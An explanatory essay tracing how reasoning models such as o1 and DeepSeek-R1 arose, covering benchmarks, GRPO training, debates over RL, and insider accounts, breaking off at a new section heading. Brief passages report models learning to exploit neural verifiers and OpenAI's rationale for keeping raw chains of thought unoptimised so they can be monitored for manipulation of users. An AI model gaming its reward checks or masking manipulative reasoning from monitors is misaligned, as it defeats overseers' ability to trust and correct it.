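On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in ChatGPT. It also published scores for o1-preview and for the full o1, which it was still preparing for release. The table shows each model's percentage score with a single attempt at each problem, except in the Codeforces row, which shows the percentage of human competitors the model outranked. AIME is an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, Codeforces runs programming contests, and GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions.

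| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| Codeforces | 11 | 62 | 89 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

GPT-4o already wrote out its steps on math problems without being asked, so its scores already included most of what chain-of-thought prompting could add. The further improvement in o1 came from training. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming and small on the general exam, where the full o1 did slightly worse than o1-preview. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and math, but not for some writing tasks.

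OpenAI disclosed very little about the method. It said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the training was "highly data-efficient". Accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the computation spent on each answer. OpenAI's charts of both trends showed computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain took a multiple of the previous computation.

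o1's highest scores also relied on the older methods of sampling many answers and selecting among them. On AIME, it scored 74% with one answer, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a "learned scoring function", or verifier, chose among 1,000. OpenAI entered a version with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points, while choosing its submissions at random from its candidate programs would have scored about 156.

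### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI didn't disclose what it rewarded, which algorithm and problems it used for training, which model it started from or how much computation it used. The announcement was compatible with rewarding correct answers, rewarding each correct step, or using a verifier to guide a search through possible steps. The prominence of the scoring function probably made the last two seem more likely than they were.

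OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary written by the model. Its main argument was that a company that wants to monitor a model's reasoning for signs of manipulating the user can't also train that reasoning to look acceptable, because the text would then stop being evidence. Reasoning without that training may be unfit to show customers, so OpenAI would keep it hidden. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and conceded that the decision had disadvantages. It did publish o1-preview's full chains of thought for several hard problems, so outsiders could see what a long one looked like.

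Willison called the new models a specialized extension of the "think step by step" trick, which he dated to Kojima and colleagues' paper of May 2022. The trick was two years older than that, but his account is a fair sample of how informed outsiders understood o1, as something they could already name and connect to a paper.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first reasoning model, is the most useful test of what it took to build one, because the company published its training method and a journal then had it peer reviewed. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025, published in Nature) describes the training, and its long supplement gives the data, costs and failures.

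The DeepSeek team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The team skipped the usual next stage, in which a model learns to imitate good answers written by people. They suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, partly because people leave out their false starts and checks when they write up a solution.

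Every training question went into the same template. It described a conversation in which an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the answer, with each part between its own pair of markers. The team gave no instructions on how to reason, to avoid biasing what the model learned.

DeepSeek calls the template a constraint on structure only, but it is also a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, with the same function as the sentence Kojima and colleagues added. If the base model had answered immediately, training would have had no reasoning to improve. The template made sure the model wrote some from the first step. This is the only part of R1-Zero's recipe that uses the prompting technique. Presumably any wording that asked for working before the answer would have been enough, and AI Dungeon players already had such wording in 2020.

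The reward came from rules. For math problems, a program checked whether the final answer matched the known one, and for programming problems, it ran the model's code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning inside the right markers, and the two rewards counted equally. Guo and colleagues avoided using neural networks as verifiers because they had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

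DeepSeek's reasoning questions consisted of about 26,000 math problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and some bug-fixing tasks. None of the math problems asked for a proof, because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is right.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Earlier work such as ReFT had used proximal policy optimization, which needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward the model should expect. When the chains are long, the reward is hard to predict from a partial solution because the model may later contradict what it wrote earlier.

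Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, drops the second network. The model attempts each question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt *i* earns reward *r_i*, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where *G* is the number of attempts and std is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

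Suppose the model tries the cafeteria problem four times and answers 27, 9, 29 and 3. Only 9 is right, so the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong attempt gets about −0.6. Later in training, when three of the four attempts succeed, each correct attempt gets about 0.6 and the wrong one gets about −1.7. Rare successes and rare failures therefore count for more than common ones. Once every attempt earns the reward for correct markers, that reward no longer affects the advantages.

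GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model. Let ρ be the probability of an attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The algorithm maximizes the average over the group of

$$\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right),$$

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, for example, there is nothing to gain from making a good attempt more than 1.2 times as likely in one update. A small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model completes the formula. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so that the model could end up far from where it began.

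If all the attempts at a question fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. The same goes for a question it always gets right. With 16 attempts, which is what DeepSeek used, a model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time will succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.844^{16} \approx 93\%.$$

A weaker model that solves it one time in 200 has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once, and would spend most of its training on questions it learns nothing from. This is a simplification, since real problems vary in difficulty, but it explains why the method depends so heavily on the starting model.

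### What the training produced

Training ran for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts apiece, so the model made more than five million attempts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

Its answers also grew much longer. Guo and colleagues found that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" were five to seven times as frequent by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and common after step 8,000. In one solution the model stopped partway through its algebra, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started the problem again.

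DeepSeek says this behavior emerged from the reward alone, and that is largely true, since no one showed R1-Zero a solution with a reversal in it during reinforcement learning. But the paper attributes the growth in length "only" to the model's own adaptation, which its methods section doesn't quite support. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and it reports that length and accuracy both jumped as a result. The use of "wait" surged at about the same point. The counts of reflective words also aren't adjusted for answer length, so some of the rise comes from longer answers.

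The computing bill was small. Training R1-Zero took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000, and it prices the whole of R1 at $294,000. These figures exclude salaries, failed experiments and the training of the base model, which cost far more.

### R1 and Kimi k1.5

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in more stages. It took several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and another model rewrite them in a readable first-person style, and fine-tuned the base model on them. It then applied more reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

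DeepSeek used chain-of-thought prompting in its 2022 form to produce some of R1's training data. It gave its ordinary chat model a few worked examples to get short chains for trivial sums, and prompted the same model for chains on some questions outside mathematics. Prompting was a convenient way to produce this part of the data, which had little to do with R1's scores. Putting worked examples in the finished model's prompt, as the original technique did, consistently makes R1 worse.

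R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for OpenAI's December version of o1. The 2024 problems might have leaked into the training text, so DeepSeek also tested R1 on the new 2025 exam, where R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%. R1's Codeforces rating was 2,029, and o1's was 2,061. DeepSeek took o1's results from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from China.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, published its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that both models learned to improve their own lines of reasoning through reinforcement learning, and credits o1 with the approach. Neither team had time to copy the other, but their work wasn't independent of OpenAI's. Two such models within months of o1 would be expected if everyone learned from its announcement what to try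 and any well-equipped laboratory could then do it.

Researchers elsewhere built on R1 quickly. One of them told Scientific American that R1 had been "quite influential" (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*), and DeepSeek lists three groups whose 2025 work R1 inspired.

### The same method on smaller models

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, these small models repeated themselves and couldn't use the extra length. The team saw real gains only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. It advises other researchers to use a large enough base model before judging whether the method works.

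Another of its experiments complicates this. The team trained Qwen2-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the standard instruction-tuned version. So a small model can benefit from this training if it has already been trained heavily on mathematics. Size probably matters mostly because larger models start out more capable and get some of their first attempts right.

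DeepSeek chose this model because it came out in August 2024, before o1, and so could not have picked up a reasoning model's writing from the web. The sentence reporting the run could mean either that only the base model predates o1 or that the experiment does too. The stated purpose requires only that the model does. If DeepSeek also ran the experiment before o1 appeared, it was already rewarding correct answers at this scale when OpenAI announced o1, and o1 mattered less to its choice of method than the dates suggest.

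The table compares reinforcement learning with distillation, which here means fine-tuning a smaller model on R1's written solutions. The scores are percentages for one attempt at AIME 2024.

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's own | 9.3 |
| Qwen2-Math, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | R1's solutions | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 |
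| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | R1's solutions | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | R1's solutions | 72.6 |

The fairest comparison is between the two rows for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which share a base model. Training the model to copy R1's chains of thought worked far better than reinforcement learning. It also took only two or three passes through the data, while reinforcement learning took more than 10,000 steps.

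This lends some support to OpenAI's remark about competitive advantage. Developers with access to a good reasoning model's raw chains can skip most of the work of producing them, and can then train a model with 1.5 billion parameters that beats GPT-4o at competition mathematics. By releasing R1 with its chains visible, DeepSeek gave them a large supply of reasoning steps to train on, which was much more than the 2022 papers' finding that such steps help.

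DeepSeek did all these runs itself, so they aren't an independent check on its claims. But the company has little reason to exaggerate its failures with small models, and those failures make its method look harder to reproduce.

### Whether the ability was there already

Because reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own attempts, it may teach the model nothing new and only bring out what the base model could already do sometimes.

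In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They found that the base model could already produce the reasoning that the trained model wrote, and that training changed how often this reasoning came up. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training.

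Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 2% of attempts. One attempt will usually fail, but 256 attempts will include at least one success about 99% of the time, so the model can already solve the problem. Reinforcement learning might raise the success rate to 60%, which helps a lot if the model gets one attempt but very little if someone is willing to check 256 answers. On a different problem, the training might reduce a rare but successful approach from 2% of attempts to zero, so the model could no longer solve that problem even with 256 attempts.

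Yue and colleagues also found that six popular reinforcement learning algorithms performed about equally well. Distillation, however, could give a model patterns of reasoning that its base model lacked. This agrees with the gap in DeepSeek's table between the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model.

Other researchers dispute the general conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its base if the choice and order of the problems are planned. If so, the limit that Yue's team found would come from the usual way of training, not from reinforcement learning itself. Guo and colleagues take a position in between, writing that base models have substantial untapped potential, which resembles Yue's position, but also expecting reinforcement learning to carry models past human ability wherever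 answers can be checked.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) also supports the idea that models can already reason without being prompted to. Most researchers, like Wei and colleagues, had used "greedy" decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Wang and Zhou instead took the top several candidates for the first token of the answer, let the model continue from each one without a prompt asking for steps, and read the results.

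In the cafeteria problem, the most likely first token might be a number, which commits the model to an answer before it has worked through the problem. The fourth or fifth most likely might be an ordinary word such as "The", after which the model describes the apples, subtracts 20 and adds 6. Wang and Zhou found that chains of thought like this occur naturally among the alternatives. They also found that the model tended to be more confident in its final answer when it had reached it through a chain, so confidence can be used to pick out the good continuations. Confidence here is the gap in probability between the most likely token in the answer and the runner-up.

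*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* tested its method on Google's PaLM 2, among other models. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) reports that the method raised the score of PaLM 2's large version on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%. The method requires generating several continuations per question, and its confidence measure works less well when there is no short, definite answer.

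Kojima and colleagues' comparison of prompts had already suggested that their exact wording mattered little. This result goes further, because anyone who sampled several answers from a large enough model, instead of reading only the most probable one, had a fair chance of seeing it reason unprompted. AI Dungeon players could do a crude version of this with the button for getting a new reply. The result also means that a laboratory could have run reinforcement learning on base models without asking for steps. Attempts that happened to include steps would have been right more often, so the training would have made them more common, though asking for steps in the template saved time.

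### Which ingredient was scarce

Guo and colleagues argue that the pre-trained model already has the potential to reason, and that hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computation can bring it out without large-scale human annotation. A researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* similarly says that reinforcement learning suits mathematics and code because their answers can be verified, whereas people's taste in chatbot replies is subjective.

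The training questions were easy to get. DeepSeek took its math problems only from competitions held before 2023, to keep them separate from the tests, so anyone could have collected them by the end of 2022. A suitable algorithm was also available. With careful tuning by DeepSeek's team, the older proximal policy optimization came close to GRPO on the MATH problems, and the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared hardly differed.

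The basic idea of rewarding right answers was also public, in STaR and then in ReFT, but choosing it over the alternatives was harder. DeepSeek's team also tried rewarding individual steps, as research in 2023 had recommended, and found that steps are hard to define, hard to check automatically and open to exploitation. They tried a tree search modeled on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, but there are vastly more ways to continue a paragraph than a board game, and the network meant to guide the search was too hard to train. Rewarding right answers was simpler than either method, and it worked. A team that believed o1 relied on search or a step verifier could have lost months trying to build one.

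A strong base model was much scarcer. The method did nothing for DeepSeek's own small models, and the company released R1 only a month after V3, in January 2025, which suggests that the team had been waiting for its base model. In 2022 very few organizations had a comparable model. Computation mattered mainly because pre-training such a model required so much of it, while the reinforcement learning itself used far less. The engineering was harder than that smaller amount of compute suggests. Sampling millions of attempts, each up to tens of thousands of tokens long, from a model with 671 billion parameters took a purpose-built system that moved models in and out of memory between stages.

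But the base model can't fully explain OpenAI's timing, because Lightman and colleagues already had GPT-4, a large set of checkable problems and a verifier in May 2023, 16 months before o1. The intervening time may have gone to engineering, to finding out which of the possible rewards worked on a large model, or to other priorities. Published experiments can't settle this.

DeepSeek and Moonshot also had an advantage over OpenAI because they knew that a reasoning model could be built. A team that sees no improvement from a 7-billion-parameter model, then none from a 16-billion one, has good reason to stop. After o1 came out in September 2024, such a team also had good reason to try a bigger model. The 2022 papers could not have given it that reason.

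No experiment isolates the effect of the 2022 papers on chain-of-thought prompting, because everyone who built a reasoning model already knew about the technique. Guo and colleagues cite those papers and present R1-Zero as a solution to the weaknesses of prompting, chiefly its dependence on human-written examples. So the papers shaped how DeepSeek described its problem, but a team that had read only the scratchpad paper and STaR could have set itself the same problem.

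The 2022 papers may have had an effect that citations don't show. DeepSeek found that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data ends in July 2024, before o1, so these answers came from chat models, which by then wrote out their steps on math problems by default. If the papers encouraged developers to train models to do this, they influenced DeepSeek-V3-Base through its training text, whether or not its engineers had read them. PaLM 2, released in 2023, could have been trained on similar text, which slightly weakens Wang and Zhou's finding as evidence about 2020.

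Using a base model from before August 2024, as DeepSeek did with Qwen2-Math, rules out training text written by reasoning models but not text written by chatbots. A clean test would need a strong model trained only on text from before 2022, and no one seems to have built one. The closest evidence comes from older work on weaker models. The original GPT-3 did better on MultiArith when it wrote out its steps, and GPT-J, released in 2021, improved by training on its own chains of thought. These models could reason in steps before the chain-of-thought papers could have influenced their training data, but far less well than the base model R1-Zero started from.

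## Insiders' accounts: where the laboratories got the idea

Several of the people involved have described what OpenAI's researchers had in mind in the years before o1, which published experiments can't show. They did so in a blog post, on podcasts and anonymously to reporters. All of these accounts date from 2023 or later, when everyone in the field knew that models did better when they wrote out their reasoning. People tend to remember having foreseen a success, and most of these speakers also had something to gain from their version.

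### OpenAI before the January 2022 paper

Paul Christiano's account dates the idea earliest. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he mentions in a parenthesis that people at OpenAI, whom he doesn't name, discussed chain of thought before the company trained GPT-3, which would put those discussions no later than the spring of 2020.

Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI and had long been interested in the idea. A footnote cites a 2015 post of his and his 2016 proposal, ALBA, in which, as he now summarises it, models solve harder problems by using chain of thought and splitting up tasks. He very probably raised this with colleagues. But ALBA was a proposal for training future systems. Researchers at OpenAI could have discussed written steps at length without suspecting that a model trained only to continue text would get sums right if asked to show its working.

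The claim also helped Christiano argue that the evaluation group at his research center should publish more of what it learned about models, since that is easier to justify if people would discover ideas like chain of thought anyway. He admits that he included the footnote mostly because he was proud of how well his old picture had held up.

The archived posts bear out his timing, "within 2 months" of GPT-3's release, better than his claim that the discoveries were independent.

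Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gave a fuller account in 2025 on Sequoia Capital's podcast *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He said that when GPT-3 had just finished training, the plan looked fairly obvious to people inside OpenAI: train bigger models, have them handle more than text, and eventually build one that could use a computer. They were also "beginning to make experiments with test time compute". In 2021, after the group that founded Anthropic had left, OpenAI started to develop the idea of reasoning in earnest.

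OpenAI's publications are consistent with the 2021 date, since the company released GSM8K and its first verifier that year. The 2020 experiments are harder to interpret because McGrew may not have been talking about written steps. A verifier that picks the best of many sampled solutions also uses a lot of test-time compute, but it doesn't change how the model writes them.

He explained why reasoning mattered with the example of multiplying two five-digit numbers, which a person can do with time and paper but not on the spot. He said that even GPT-3 didn't really have a scratchpad for this, and that OpenAI then began to see "glimmers of this publicly", such as thinking step by step.

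That remark comes closer than anything else in these OpenAI accounts to crediting the published work on prompting, but it is ambiguous. McGrew may have meant that the public results encouraged his researchers, or only that outsiders were starting to notice what OpenAI already knew. He also seems to have simplified the history in his memory. AI Dungeon players had given GPT-3 a scratchpad of sorts for this kind of sum in July 2020, and it had worked at least some of the time.

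McGrew thought the powerful idea was a chain of thought that the model learns to guide for itself. He argued that a model can't learn to think well by copying people, because their thoughts stay in their heads and most of what they publish is the finished result. In his account, the prompt was a sign that there was something to pursue, and OpenAI's own contribution was the training. He had run the research he was describing. He also believed that the field already has every fundamental idea it needs for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and an account in which the roadmap was obvious in 2020 suits that view.

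### The team that built o1

Three researchers who worked on o1 described a much less obvious path in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, in October 2024, a few weeks after the release of o1-preview. Brown said that OpenAI's leaders were convinced something in this direction had to work and kept funding it through the early setbacks, but that the way there was never clear and a lot of the research failed. Lightman said he had less conviction than Brown at the beginning. Akkaya, who had joined to work on robots, said she had been wrong several times about the path to general AI. Employees would be expected to praise their leaders during a product launch. The admissions of doubt are more believable because they don't benefit the speakers.

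Lightman had been at OpenAI for about two and a half years, which puts his arrival in the spring of 2022. He came after the January paper and can't say from experience what the company knew before it. He had spent most of his time trying to make models better at math, and his colleagues and he had built several specialised systems for it. (One of OpenAI's math teams is called MathGen, as Alexander Wei, a member of it and not to be confused with Jason Wei, told Scientific American in an interview about the company's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad.)

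Then the team trained a model with the method that became o1, after what Lightman called a bunch of fixes and changes. It scored higher on their math tests than any of the specialised systems. The researchers read its chains of thought and saw it get stuck, write that something was wrong, and step back to look for another approach. Lightman had thought he would never see this from a model that only predicts one token after another.

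Brown arrived after ChatGPT came out, with a background in programs that play poker. He compared the language models of the time with AlphaGo, which spent about 30 seconds on a move and was noticeably worse than the best human players if it had to answer instantly. AlphaGo used that time for a tree search that suited Go but didn't work for poker. Brown wanted a general way for a language model to spend longer on a question.

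The team had long discussions about how to get a model to recognise its mistakes or try a different approach. They eventually decided to at least try the simplest thing as a baseline, which was to let the model think for longer. The abilities they had been discussing appeared without anyone designing them. According to Lightman, Brown would ask at various points in the project, "Why don't we let the model think for longer?", and each time they did, the model got better.

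This accounts for some of the 16 months between *Let's Verify Step by Step* and o1. OpenAI's researchers seem to have reached a simple method after trying complicated ones, much as DeepSeek's team tried step rewards and tree search before settling on rewarding right answers. Engineering also took time. Lightman said that academics who joined OpenAI used to be surprised by how much of the work was building systems at a scale no one had tried.

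The three weren't free to describe o1's training, so the interview is weak evidence of which papers they had used. *Let's Verify Step by Step* is better evidence because it cites both prompting papers, and OpenAI lists three of its authors, Lightman, Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, among o1's main contributors. So some of the people who built o1 knew the 2022 papers by May 2023. But Cobbe and Kosaraju had been working with GSM8K's written solutions since 2021.

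### Q*, Strawberry and the comparison with STaR

None of the three gave a date for when the method started to work. The best clues come from the press. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI regarded a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") as a breakthrough. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) reports that rumors of a major advance had spread in the days before the company's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, that month. The day before the attempt, Altman had told an audience that he had been in the room within the last couple of weeks as the company pushed back the frontier of discovery.

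Altman didn't say what he had seen, and chief executives of companies that need capital often say such things. If he meant Q*, and if Q* was the moment that Lightman described, then OpenAI had its result about ten months before it released o1-preview. Both assumptions are guesses, though they fit the other dates. By then reasoning was an established line of research at the company. At a 2023 event, OpenAI introduced Mark Chen, later one of the leaders of the o1 project, as a head of research who focused on reasoning and on models that handle more than text.

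In July 2024 Reuters reported on the project again, under a new name, in *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), drawing on an internal document and people who knew about the work. Two sources had watched demonstrations earlier that year in which, according to OpenAI staff, Q* answered science and math questions that no commercial model could handle. The document was a plan for using Strawberry models to browse the web and carry out research over long periods.

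Reuters' most important evidence on the origin of reasoning models came from a source who said that Strawberry resembled STaR, the 2022 method in which a model trains on its own chains of thought that reached the right answer. Reuters also quoted Noah Goodman, a Stanford professor who helped create STaR, as saying that the method could in theory take language models beyond human intelligence, which he found "both exciting and terrifying".

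Goodman was talking about his own paper. The article states that he had no connection to OpenAI and wasn't familiar with Strawberry, so his words don't confirm the comparison. The internal document doesn't confirm it either, because it described what Strawberry was supposed to make possible, not how it worked. A source told Reuters that Strawberry's workings were a closely kept secret even within OpenAI, so it isn't clear how much the person who made the comparison could have known.

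o1 probably does resemble STaR, since OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which STaR's loop approximates. But the resemblance is weak evidence that o1 came from STaR, because any method that rewards a model for chains with right answers will resemble STaR. OpenAI's list of contributors to o1 doesn't include Goodman or STaR's two lead authors, Eric Zelikman and Yuhuai Wu.

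Even if the laboratories got the idea from STaR, its connection to the prompting papers is weak, because what STaR took from them was easy to replace.

The article may have mattered more as a disclosure. Its readers learned, two months before o1 came out, that OpenAI was using a special method after pre-training, that it worked on hard math, and that it looked similar to a publicly available method. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI had been signalling to developers and other outsiders that it was close to releasing much better reasoning. That summer, Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business* that OpenAI, which was looking to raise more money, hoped to launch Strawberry in a chatbot by the fall.

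OpenAI's competitors had hints about its reasoning project before September 2024, though some of the people who gave them had a motive to make the project sound impressive. Public accounts often date the start of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's work on reasoning models to the release of o1, but it may have begun earlier.

### Accounts from other laboratories

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the change in an essay dated 29 January, nine days after DeepSeek released R1 (Willison, 2025, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*). He wrote that companies mainly scaled up pre-training from 2020 to 2023, and that using reinforcement learning to train models to produce chains of thought became a new focus in 2024. He named Anthropic and DeepSeek among the companies that had taken this up, and called OpenAI perhaps the most notable.

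He knew both companies from the inside. He had led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and McGrew remembers him as one of the people in the room when GPT-3 was new. But he was writing about when companies began to spend heavily on the idea, and he doesn't say who thought of it. He also had reasons to describe a shift across the whole industry. The essay was about DeepSeek and American controls on chip exports, and such a shift makes a Chinese company's success look less surprising and OpenAI's lead look smaller.

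Amodei's dates are still a problem for the view that publication sped up reasoning models. By his account, for about two years after the 2022 papers, the leading companies put most of their effort into making pre-trained models bigger. If the papers had persuaded them that chains of thought were worth training, they were slow to fund that work. One reply is that small teams at OpenAI were working on it the whole time, and that research has to succeed on a small scale before anyone pays for a large one. Another is that the papers made pre-training itself more attractive, because written steps helped the biggest models most. Amodei's few sentences are compatible with either reply.

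McGrew describes 2024 differently. He says OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, and that the approach then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic "in a few months".

Jerry Tworek, whom OpenAI lists as the overall lead of o1, also believes the company was well ahead. He joined in 2019 and worked on the approach from its Q* days until it became o1. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises a 2026 interview in which he said that OpenAI lost its head start by making mistakes and moving too slowly, while Google made many good decisions. He also said that scaling up reinforcement learning was less powerful than he once believed. Tworek left because he wanted to do riskier research than OpenAI would support, so he isn't a neutral judge of how well it used its lead. But having led o1, he has little reason to play down the method.

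McGrew and Tworek agree that OpenAI led, while Amodei's wording is consistent with several companies having reached the method separately. DeepSeek published GRPO months before o1, which is some evidence that they could have. The accounts are easier to reconcile if the other laboratories already had the components and some early experiments, and learned from OpenAI's announcement how far the method could be taken.

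In each of these accounts, the news that spread between laboratories in 2024 was about training. Every developer already knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which was two years old by then.

### Researchers who changed employers

Researchers also bring ideas with them when they change jobs. OpenAI published a long list of people who worked on o1, with 21 "foundational contributors" at the top of the research section. Jason Wei is one of the 21, and the only one of the January 2022 paper's nine authors anywhere on the list. The table shows him with some of the others on the list whose earlier work is relevant to reasoning models.

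| Person | Earlier work | Role in o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Wei | First author of the January 2022 prompting paper, at Google | Foundational contributor |
| Hyung Won Chung | Colleague of Wei's at Google | Foundational contributor |
| Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju | OpenAI's verifiers, 2021 and 2023 | Foundational contributors |
| Hunter Lightman | OpenAI's step-by-step verifier, 2023 | Foundational contributor |
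| Noam Brown | Programs that play poker | Foundational contributor |
| Jonathan Uesato | Comparison of outcome and process rewards, at DeepMind, 2022 | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| Shane Gu | Co-author of the "Let's think step by step" paper | Not listed |

The names are in alphabetical order and the categories are broad, so the list doesn't show who contributed which idea. It does show that more of the central team came from OpenAI's own work on verifiers than from the work on prompting.

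According to *Jason Wei CV*, Wei joined Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, as a resident in October 2020, became a research engineer in December 2021 and a research scientist in June 2022, was a senior research scientist by October 2022, and moved to OpenAI in February 2023. His move came more than a year after OpenAI began working on verifiers and nine months before the Q* rumors.

The invited talks on Wei's CV start in January 2022, the month the paper first appeared, and he gave nine before he changed companies. The first was at Stanford's language processing seminar. The CV doesn't give the talk's subject, but if Wei discussed written steps, some of the Stanford researchers who published STaR two months later could have heard about the idea in person.

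Publication brings researchers promotions and invitations of this kind, and these are the best evidence that the papers had influence through the people who wrote them. If Google had kept the experiments to itself, OpenAI might never have noticed Wei. But his other work would also have attracted recruiters. He was a lead author of a 2021 paper on fine-tuning models to follow instructions, and of a 2022 paper on abilities that appear only in large models. On his website, Wei writes that his research "popularized chain-of-thought prompting" and does not claim to have invented it.

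Chung's case is similar. He and Wei overlapped at Google and both contributed to a paper on instruction fine-tuning. According to OODA Loop's *Meta reportedly scores two more high-profile OpenAI researchers*, Chung worked on o1 and on OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research. Wired's sources said both men left for Meta in July 2025, and The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025) repeated this. Within three and a half years of the chain-of-thought paper, Wei, its first author, had therefore worked for Google and OpenAI and was on his way to Meta.

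Shane Gu co-authored the paper that got a model to reason by adding one sentence to the prompt, and he now helps train models that reason without that prompt. On his website, Gu says that he was a researcher at Google and a visiting professor at the University of Tokyo, then a senior researcher on OpenAI's ChatGPT team, and that he now leads a team at Google DeepMind in "Gemini Thinking and Post-Training", the part of Google that works on its reasoning models. He gives no dates for the moves. He apparently did not work on o1 while at OpenAI.

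Researchers also take unpublished ideas with them when they change employers. McGrew described a project at OpenAI, before the Anthropic founders left, to build a model that could use a computer. One of the two people on it went to Anthropic, which later released such a system, and the other stayed and developed OpenAI's version, Operator, so neither company needed a paper from the other. Such moves have continued. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported in August that Lilian Weng, who had a supporting leadership role on o1 and then co-founded the startup Thinking Machines, was returning to OpenAI, and that Google had lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic a month earlier.

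This limits how long Google could have kept chain-of-thought prompting to itself. If Google had never published the technique and OpenAI had still hired Wei, he would have arrived in February 2023 knowing the results of a year or more of unpublished experiments. His contract would have kept him from handing over Google's data, but would hardly have stopped him from suggesting that a model write out its steps. OpenAI would have learned of the results about 13 months later than it did, but still 19 months before it released o1-preview.

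## Dates and trends: how fast each disclosure was taken up

Researchers outside the leading laboratories learned about having models write out their reasoning steps from three disclosures. In July 2020, players and hobbyists posted transcripts that showed the idea but didn't measure it. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues published it in a Google paper with scores and prompts that others could copy. In September 2024, OpenAI showed what a model could do after training on long chains of thought, but withheld the method.

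Comparing how soon other groups followed each disclosure gives a rough natural experiment, but three cases are very few. The field also had far more people and money in 2024 than in 2020.

### Who followed, and when

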